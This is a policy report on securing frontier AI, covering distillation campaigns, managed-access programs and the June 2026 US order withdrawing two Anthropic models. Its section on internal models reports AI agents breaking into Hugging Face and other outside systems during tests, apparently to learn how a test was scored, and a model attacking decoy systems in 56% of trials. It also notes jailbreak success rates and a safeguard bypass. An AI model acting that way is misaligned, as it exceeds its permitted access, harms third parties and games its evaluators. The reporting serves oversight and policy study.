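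Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the labs to do more to protect their models. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. It concludes that a law with inspections and penalties would provide the most security but cost industry the most. Making security a condition of federal contracts would be a lighter requirement, but it would bind only companies that want to sell to the government. Voluntary cooperation would be the least expensive option for developers, but also the least secure.

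### What distillation copies

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without touching the weights, by training another model, usually called the student, on its answers. In the simplest version, training reduces

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is the stronger model's answer, and *p*_θ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, assigns to each token given the ones before it. Lowering *L* makes the student more likely to write what the stronger model wrote.

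Distillation, which trains a "student" model on another model's answers, can transfer skills that show up in those answers, such as writing code, using tools or working through a problem step by step. The student does not get the weights, the training data or abilities the prompts never called on. Its developer also has to train it to a decent level first. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), safeguards usually get lost. That seems likely, since a competitor chooses which answers to keep and has little use for refusals.

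AI companies also routinely distill their own models to make cheaper ones, and Fortune (2026) raises the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's complaint is about competitors that use false accounts, break its terms of service and operate from places where it does not sell access.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

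| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies on politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A limit on each account would therefore have caught little, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical kinds of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Many prompts asked for the same narrow skill with small variations, or told Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes good training material. Anthropic says that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of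 senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The developers got access through resellers that run thousands of accounts at once and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic now shares warning signs with other labs and cloud companies, and checks educational, research and startup accounts more strictly. It is also trying to make answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers.

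None of this helps much if the copier never contacts the provider. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that a developer can buy conversations that other people have had with a model. The provider sees only those people's normal use.

Chip controls can hold back the training of a good student model, and large-scale reinforcement learning after distillation, but they do little to stop the distillation itself. Anthropic's argument that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because copying on this scale takes advanced chips, is only partly convincing. At 1,000 tokens per answer, 16 million exchanges yield 16 billion tokens. Training a model of 100 billion weights on them takes about 10²² FLOP, which a cluster at the American rental limit could do in nine hours. Training that model in the first place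 took about 600 times as much computation.

Anthropic also suggests that distillation explains much of the rapid progress that people cite as proof that chip controls have failed. Its figures only weakly support this for DeepSeek, which accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, though DeepSeek may have taken more elsewhere. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders can't check its traffic data.

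Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a similar accusation against AI companies based in China. American developers were also taking their concerns to the authorities. China responded by threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

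### A short-lived export control on weights

The United States has tried once to create an export classification specifically for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), exporting these weights to any country would have required a license. BIS would normally have refused a license if the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the United States and a group of close allies.

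The rule also covered models trained abroad on controlled chips. Companies from the allied countries could receive weights without a license only if they stored them in facilities that met security requirements.

Open-weight models were exempt. BIS had little choice about this, because export law generally doesn't cover published technology. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, so that companies wouldn't need a license for something weaker than a free download. But this second exemption meant that every new open release could reduce the number of models the control covered. The fixed threshold would also have become less restrictive as training methods improved, like the limit on rented compute.

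Companies were supposed to start complying on May 15, 2025. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster.

A license requirement could have influenced where American companies put their models, but it would not have stopped a hacker. The security requirements for storing weights abroad might have prevented some thefts, and the government could still set such requirements without a worldwide licensing system.

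### The dispute over open weights

Securing weights is pointless if the developer publishes them. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the known frontier models from China are open. An open release gives a model to every attacker at once, as well as to everyone trying to stop them, whereas theft usually gives it to one attacker, who has good reason to keep it secret.

Defenders such as banks and hospitals can use an open-weight model to search their own software for flaws without sending confidential code to an outside company, and they can adapt the model to their own systems. Researchers can study the weights directly. Countries without a frontier developer get a model that no foreign company or government can switch off. The US order of June 2026 restricting Anthropic's best models made losing access a practical concern. Hiscott and Hendrycks report on an open letter that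 summer about the importance of open-weight models.

The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that its developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. If a closed model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, its provider can add a filter the same day. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but the old one keeps working. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes these risks and reports that, according to researchers, open models are helping China close the gap with the United States. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found that the open models it tested on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks trailed the best closed ones but were often capable enough to be a concern.

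Much of the disagreement is about what a particular release would add. If an equally capable model is already available, another one gives attackers little, and banning American releases would mostly send users to Chinese models. But the first open model with a new dangerous ability ends the delay for everyone. RAND takes no side on open releases in general and says the decision should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access.

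The case for keeping weights closed is stronger for biological abilities than for hacking. Releasing a model that can hack helps defenders as well as attackers, because defenders can use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Hospitals have no comparable way to protect patients from a new virus. For hacking, a developer could keep the model closed while defenders use it to fix the most serious flaws, then publish the weights.

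## Giving defenders a model before everyone else

Keeping a model's weights secret gives defenders time, but they can't do much with that time unless they can use the model. Developers therefore increasingly use managed access, letting vetted users use the model first. This shortens the defenders' wait, *D* in the earlier formula, but it is hard to do without also shortening the attackers' wait.

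*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defense think tank RUSI, traces the practice to 2019. OpenAI worried that people might use its text generator GPT-2 for propaganda, so it shared the model early with selected partners and published it in stages, giving people time to study the effects of each stage before the next. Anyone could eventually download GPT-2, whereas the programs of 2026 hold back some abilities from the public with no fixed end date.

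### How managed access works

1. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities.
2. It chooses the first users. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, suggest looking for reach, as with cloud companies that protect many customers, or for severe consequences, as with power and water utilities.
3. It verifies who the applicants are and whether their own security is good enough to keep attackers out of their accounts.
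4. It sets what they may do with the model, and on which systems.
5. It logs their use and looks for abuse.
6. It lets in more users as it learns from the first ones.
7. It decides when to stop. The restriction has little purpose once safeguards can block misuse by the general public, or once attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an example of the testing in detail. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "critical" if, for instance, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Its Astra model scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did well, and during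 the test it also found and exploited two flaws nobody had reported. In a separate test with outside software, it took over a computer through a hardened browser that had only opened a file.

A working exploit is strong evidence of a model's hacking ability, but a failed test doesn't rule that ability out, because better tools or more computing power might reveal it.

### Who got in

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, after finding that its unreleased Mythos Preview model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could use it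 to search their own code and open-source software for flaws, and to run penetration tests (practice break-ins).

Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 for every million tokens the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. If searching one program takes 100 million tokens, as in the earlier example, and the model writes a tenth of them, the search costs $3,500. The full $100 million in credits would cover about 29,000 such searches. $3,500 is a trivial expense for Apple but a significant one for a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program.

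In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing. They were spread across more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and the program's roughly 200 members were at most one in a thousand of them.

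OpenAI intended its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber, to be much larger. It started in February 2026 and by April was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that access should depend on objective checks, and that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Willison (2026) describes one such check, in which applicants submitted a photo of a government ID for the identity company Persona to process.

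The two approaches were closer than this suggests. OpenAI gave most verified users a version of its ordinary models that refused security work less often. It limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained specifically for such work, to a small group of vetted companies and researchers. When it introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, it again began with a limited preview.

By late 2026 both companies had tiered access programs. OpenAI had renamed its program Daybreak, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that Glasswing members would move to the "Specialized Access" tier of a single larger program.

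| User | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Models block most security work | Standard safeguards, with code review and patching allowed |
| Verified defender | Defense Access, open to individuals | Daybreak Blue, open to individuals |
| Vetted organization that tests defenses by attacking them | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red, including GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Most trusted organizations | Specialized Access | GPT-6 Cyber, after a separate approval |

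Developers have not always widened access as planned. In September, OpenAI said it would extend Astra's advanced security functions to Daybreak Blue once a small group of testers had used them. Late in the year, OpenAI still offered them only to Daybreak Red organizations and said it was working on the rest of the rollout.

### What the checks can and can't do

Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue need a physical security key as well as an identity check, so a stolen password alone won't get an attacker in. Anthropic is going further by requiring Defense Access members to stop using API keys by December 15, according to a Korean summary of its new terms, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Criminals stole API keys for several of the campaigns described earlier.

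Anthropic also requires members to let it retain data, and OpenAI may limit arrangements under which it keeps no record of a customer's requests. Without records, an AI company can't check past requests for misuse. But a bank may be reluctant to let an outside company keep records that could show exactly where the bank's software is weak.

Neither company can easily tell whether a user has permission to attack a particular server. OpenAI's rules allow testing only on systems that users own or have explicit authorization to test, but the GTG-1002 hackers claimed to have such authorization. Verification makes lying riskier because it ties the account to a real person or organization. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

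Managed access also depends on the public version of the model refusing what the vetted version will do. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and it refused 91.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts at the same rate, the chance of at least one success would be

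$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 59\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other programs that screen requests and watch for suspicious accounts, so the true figure should be lower. But a determined attacker can make many more than ten attempts, unless OpenAI closes the account first.

### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump gave the US government an official role in the procedure through an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order tells several agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

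Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

Early government testing predated the order. Tom's Hardware reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. The order added the classified threshold, the NSA's role in setting it, and a government say in who gets access next.

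The threshold covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The 30 days can also delay defenders' access. If partners have to wait for the government to finish, *D* grows by up to a month, a quarter of the current four-month lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. Defenders lose no time if the developer would have spent that month on its own tests anyway.

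The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export letter led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI released the model generally on July 9, about two weeks after the preview, once the administration had given it what Axios called a green light. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a developer can hardly refuse such a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

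On August 4, officials went over the voluntary framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but the White House did not plan to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with other governments.

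The European Union has written its powers into law, so anyone can read what its AI Office may ask for. RUSI points to Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, which let the office demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and bring in independent experts. The Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is also public, although it is a poor guide to how well a model can hack.

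The American threshold measures the dangerous ability directly, and it makes sense to keep the test questions secret because developers could train their models on them. That doesn't justify hiding the rules for choosing partners or the way to contest a decision. The European system also has gaps. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator, and the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term.

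### A small group or a large one

Each new member of an access program can fix more software, but also gives attackers another way to reach the model. Suppose each member has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its account.

| Members | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Expected thefts in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 87% | 2 |
| 10,000 | Almost certain | 100 |

The first measure, which makes even Glasswing's second stage look reckless, overstates the risk because a developer can close a stolen account but can't recall a stolen copy of the weights. If the developer takes two weeks to notice each theft, an attacker would have access for 28 days a year in a program of 200 members. With 10,000 members, about four attackers would have access at any given time. The risk therefore depends as much on how quickly the developer notices thefts as on the number of members.

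The benefits of an early-access program don't grow in proportion to its membership. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects everyone who installs the update, while the ten-thousandth member may protect only itself. This favors starting with a few organizations that make widely used software, though they can't check a hospital's own systems or the settings of a water plant's equipment.

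In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Ferren wants as many defenders as possible to have access, even if some attackers get it too. He compares this to open-source software and to bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, because both expose weaknesses but make software safer overall. He puts the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the American ones, so a cautious rollout could use up most of that lead. He also wants allies included, partly because American bases in Japan depend on local power and water.

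Bug bounties work because the owner can usually fix a flaw before many attackers know about it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. If so, thousands of new users who only search for flaws will mostly add to the backlog, while an attacker needs just one unfixed flaw. Ferren's case is much stronger for users who can repair the code themselves, and a developer could give them access to the model first.

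Ee and Kraprayoon, writing in Lawfare, defend managed access as a way to gain time. They acknowledge that it delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check and divides organizations into those with access and those without. They worry most that defenders will waste the time. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities often lack the staff to use a powerful model, so access would help them little without engineers and tools.

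RUSI doubts that the size of the group given early access is the main problem. It accepts that there are good reasons for tiers of access, but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what those excluded can do about it.

### Who chooses, and who can appeal

So far, developers choose who gets early access, and they aren't neutral. Anthropic had good reason to include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, because many organizations rely on their security products. But early access also gives the two companies an advantage over competitors that Anthropic left out.

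OpenAI's preference for objective criteria reduces this problem at the lower tiers, where it can check whether an applicant has valid identification and a security key. Even there, meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which it can't determine from an identity check.

A government role could make the choice of who gets early access more accountable, but a secret role makes it less so. The Center for American Progress points out that, under unpublished rules, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic National Committee without having to disclose it. That example is hypothetical, but small developers have a more immediate problem because they don't know what the government expects of them. Stan (2026) reports in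 *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model. An article in War on the Rocks calls for a standing body to evaluate frontier models, which the executive order avoided creating. Anthropic suggested when it launched Glasswing that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

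Courts are slow compared with an early-access period of a few months, so a rejected hospital or software maintainer would benefit more from a written reason and a quick second review by someone outside the company. The written reason shouldn't reveal exactly which warning sign led to the refusal, since some refused applicants will be attackers, but the outside reviewer could see the whole file.

### Models that stay inside the company

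A developer can also withhold a model from everyone outside the company. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

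The break-ins of July 2026 support Anthropic's point. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal hacking test, without any customer asking them to. According to an investigation by the evaluation group METR, about 700 AI agents joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. Anthropic then confirmed that its own models had broken into outside systems three times, and later disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

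Developers often test models without the safeguards they put on public versions, because they want to see everything the models can do. OpenAI believes that its public safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Without those safeguards, an internal model can be more dangerous than its public version.

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It then built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, though a model might also behave well because it recognizes a decoy.

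Outsiders see little of this. In *After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino warn that internal models are often more capable than public ones, while the government's testing agreements appear to cover only models meant for release. The June order leaves much of this gap open. Developers can ask whether a model still under development is covered, but the 30 days of government access count back from a planned release date, which a model the company never plans to release doesn't have. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA deputy director's statement that the agency wants access to "all" models. Taking part is still voluntary.

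Keeping a model internal also takes away the defenders' head start, because rivals keep catching up while nobody outside the company can use the model to prepare. The developer could search other people's software itself and report the flaws it finds, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in the weeks before Glasswing. But it would need the owners' permission to examine private code, and the owners would still have to make and install the fixes.

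## Ordering a model withdrawn: the June 2026 case

A government can also order a developer to withdraw a model that people are already using. The United States did this to two Anthropic models in June 2026, then reversed the order within three weeks.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work.

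At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before letting any foreign person use either model. The department acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone within hours but kept its older models running.

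On June 26 the department exempted a group of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic said then that it was still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad. Their access apparently still depended on the government's informal approval, even though the formal requirement had ended.

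### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The order applied to users based on their nationality as well as their location. A French engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa counted as foreign, and so did some of Anthropic's employees.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's citizenship. Business accounts are even harder to check, because one API key can serve thousands of employees or customers whom Anthropic knows nothing about. The June 26 letter avoided this problem by exempting whole organizations, including their foreign employees.

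HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship data. With that data, the company could obey a future order without cutting off Americans. That would reduce the damage but also make such orders politically easier to issue, because fewer American customers would complain.

Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Criminals have used API keys stolen from legitimate customers, and American hackers can exploit the same safeguard failures as foreign ones.

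### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, the tool it had used for Nvidia's H20 chip. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The 2018 export control law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation also lets the agency require a license when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for that concern, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person regardless of country.

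Both grounds also require something that counts as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers whether the model's weights, its answers or access to it could qualify.

The weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who work with them. Some of those employees might be needed to repair the safeguards.

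The model's answers reach the customer, and an answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled product, such as certain hacking software. But Harvard Law Review points out that the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. The department also didn't say which controlled products the models were needed for.

Access is the hardest to treat as an export because of BIS's older opinions on cloud computing. Mayer Brown also sees the Remote Access Security Act, pending in Congress, as a sign that BIS needs new authority to regulate remote use.

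The Commerce Department could argue that access to a model amounts to an export because customers can copy the model through distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that BIS doesn't treat giving a foreign national in the United States the runnable version of ordinary software as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is imperfect, since Chinese developers have already distilled American models on a large scale. But that danger would justify limits on bulk use, not a ban on even a single question.

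No court has decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court on June 23 to cancel it, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A developer that receives a similar letter will therefore have to decide within hours whether to switch off its model or risk criminal penalties while it challenges the order.

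### The case for the order and against it

David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

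Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence and that other public models could do the same things. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report.

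If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 didn't keep this ability from attackers, because they could get it from a model that no American order could switch off. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. A security researcher who had read the findings called the order an "own goal" for defense, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

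There was still a reasonable case for a brief pause. Fable 5 had the same hacking abilities as Mythos 5, with safeguards to block their use, and three days after the release nobody could be sure that one flaw wasn't a sign of a larger one. That uncertainty was a reason to test the safeguards quickly, but it didn't justify sorting users by citizenship.

The political background also made the order look suspicious. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this proves retaliation, but the government had published no criteria that could have shown it was treating Anthropic like other developers.

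### What changed before Fable 5 returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 model answers instead.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which hinders defenders too. The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to protect any model against every such technique. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

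Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). That suggests the talks were about more than one flaw.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a way around a model's safeguards is. The proposal has four criteria:

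- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

A scale like this could have helped in June, when the two sides disagreed mainly about the first point. But developers shouldn't be the only ones scoring flaws in their own products.

### Defenders and allies lose access

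Mythos 5's only users were cyber defenders, and they lost access to it for at least two weeks. The best closed models lead open-weight ones by four months, so the defenders lost access for more than a tenth of that lead. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the order hurt the people who defend against cyberattacks, although it was meant to stop those attacks.

Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their daily work had to stop partway through tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access too, usually with no claim for compensation. Using several cloud providers doesn't help if they all supplied the same withdrawn model.

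According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. RUSI reports that leaders and AI executives did not discuss the order when they met at the G7 summit in France soon afterwards.

RUSI says the cutoff strengthened the push for national AI models. A British industry group that includes the defense companies BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and the European Commission proposed measures to expand Europe's AI infrastructure. Some countries had started earlier. In February, Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America.

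Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans shouldn't see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. Americans lost access too, which mostly supports his view. But a European hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access whatever Washington intended.

### What dependent countries can do

Woodward and Rogoyski think countries without a frontier developer should stop trying to match the leaders. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars, and training costs keep rising. The European Union plans four or five data centers of roughly that size, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000 chips.

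The delay formula used earlier implies that a developer with 100,000 comparable chips would need about 7 to 11 months to match a model trained on all of Colossus 2. This assumes that each year the developer's computing power doubles and the compute needed falls three- to tenfold. Europe could therefore probably build roughly last year's best model if it were willing to keep spending billions.

They recommend a combination of cheaper measures instead:

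- negotiating guarantees of access to foreign models
- running models on domestic hardware
- keeping open-weight models as a backup
- sharing resources with neighboring countries
- training people who can test and operate the systems
- continuing to invest in basic security

They estimate that domestic infrastructure for sensitive government work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which seems realistic. One copy of the open-weight model Kimi K3 needs at least 35 H100s, which cost about $875,000 at $25,000 each. The chips for a hundred copies would cost almost $90 million, not counting servers, buildings and electricity.

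No foreign government can switch off a model that a country has saved and runs on its own machines, but the country may have trouble getting replacement chips or a newer model. Kimi K3 is also weaker than the best closed models at the most demanding security work. In a British and American government test on 41 recent browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. It could help a hospital sort security alerts or review code, but it would be a poor substitute for Mythos 5 for finding difficult flaws.

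### How well the precedents fit

In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies could not freely sell it abroad. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and the government dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski use this history to show how hard it is to control software that people can copy at almost no cost.

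The comparison with encryption software works well for open-weight models but poorly for Fable 5. Anyone with an encryption program's code could run it on an ordinary computer, whereas Fable 5's users never had a copy of the model, so the June order cut all of them off. Distillation can reproduce some of a closed model's abilities, but it takes far more work than copying a file.

Satellite navigation is a closer match, because GPS is an ongoing service that its owner can withhold. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being an American ally, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

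But a navigation system can stay useful for many years, even after a competitor launches better satellites. A national AI model falls behind within months, and attackers may be using a newer one. So most countries will probably settle for a partial backup instead of building an AI equivalent of Galileo.

The GPS history also weakens Woodward and Rogoyski's own proposal for access guarantees. They say other countries never fully believe such assurances, even from a friendly country. A guarantee would be more convincing if it were harder for the United States to break, for example because a treaty required 30 days' notice or compensation.

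### What a workable order would need

The June order had no published criteria, gave almost no warning, and at first exempted nobody. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) says the United States lacks both a trusted way to evaluate such risks and proportionate remedies. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish technical thresholds under a category it uses for newly controlled items, so every developer would know which models concern the government.

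Congress could also create a new procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill sets a similar threshold for harm but requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court first.

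| | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason required | A national security concern, with few details | Present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable and imminent risk of similar harm |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | Federal court |
| Warning | 90 minutes | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | The court case itself |
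| During a dispute | Model stays off | Model stays off unless the order is suspended | Model stays available until a court blocks it |

The FRONTIER Act's criteria might have prevented the June order. Under the bill, a model's help in making weapons counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". If weaker public models could do everything described in Amazon's report, the report alone would not have met that test.

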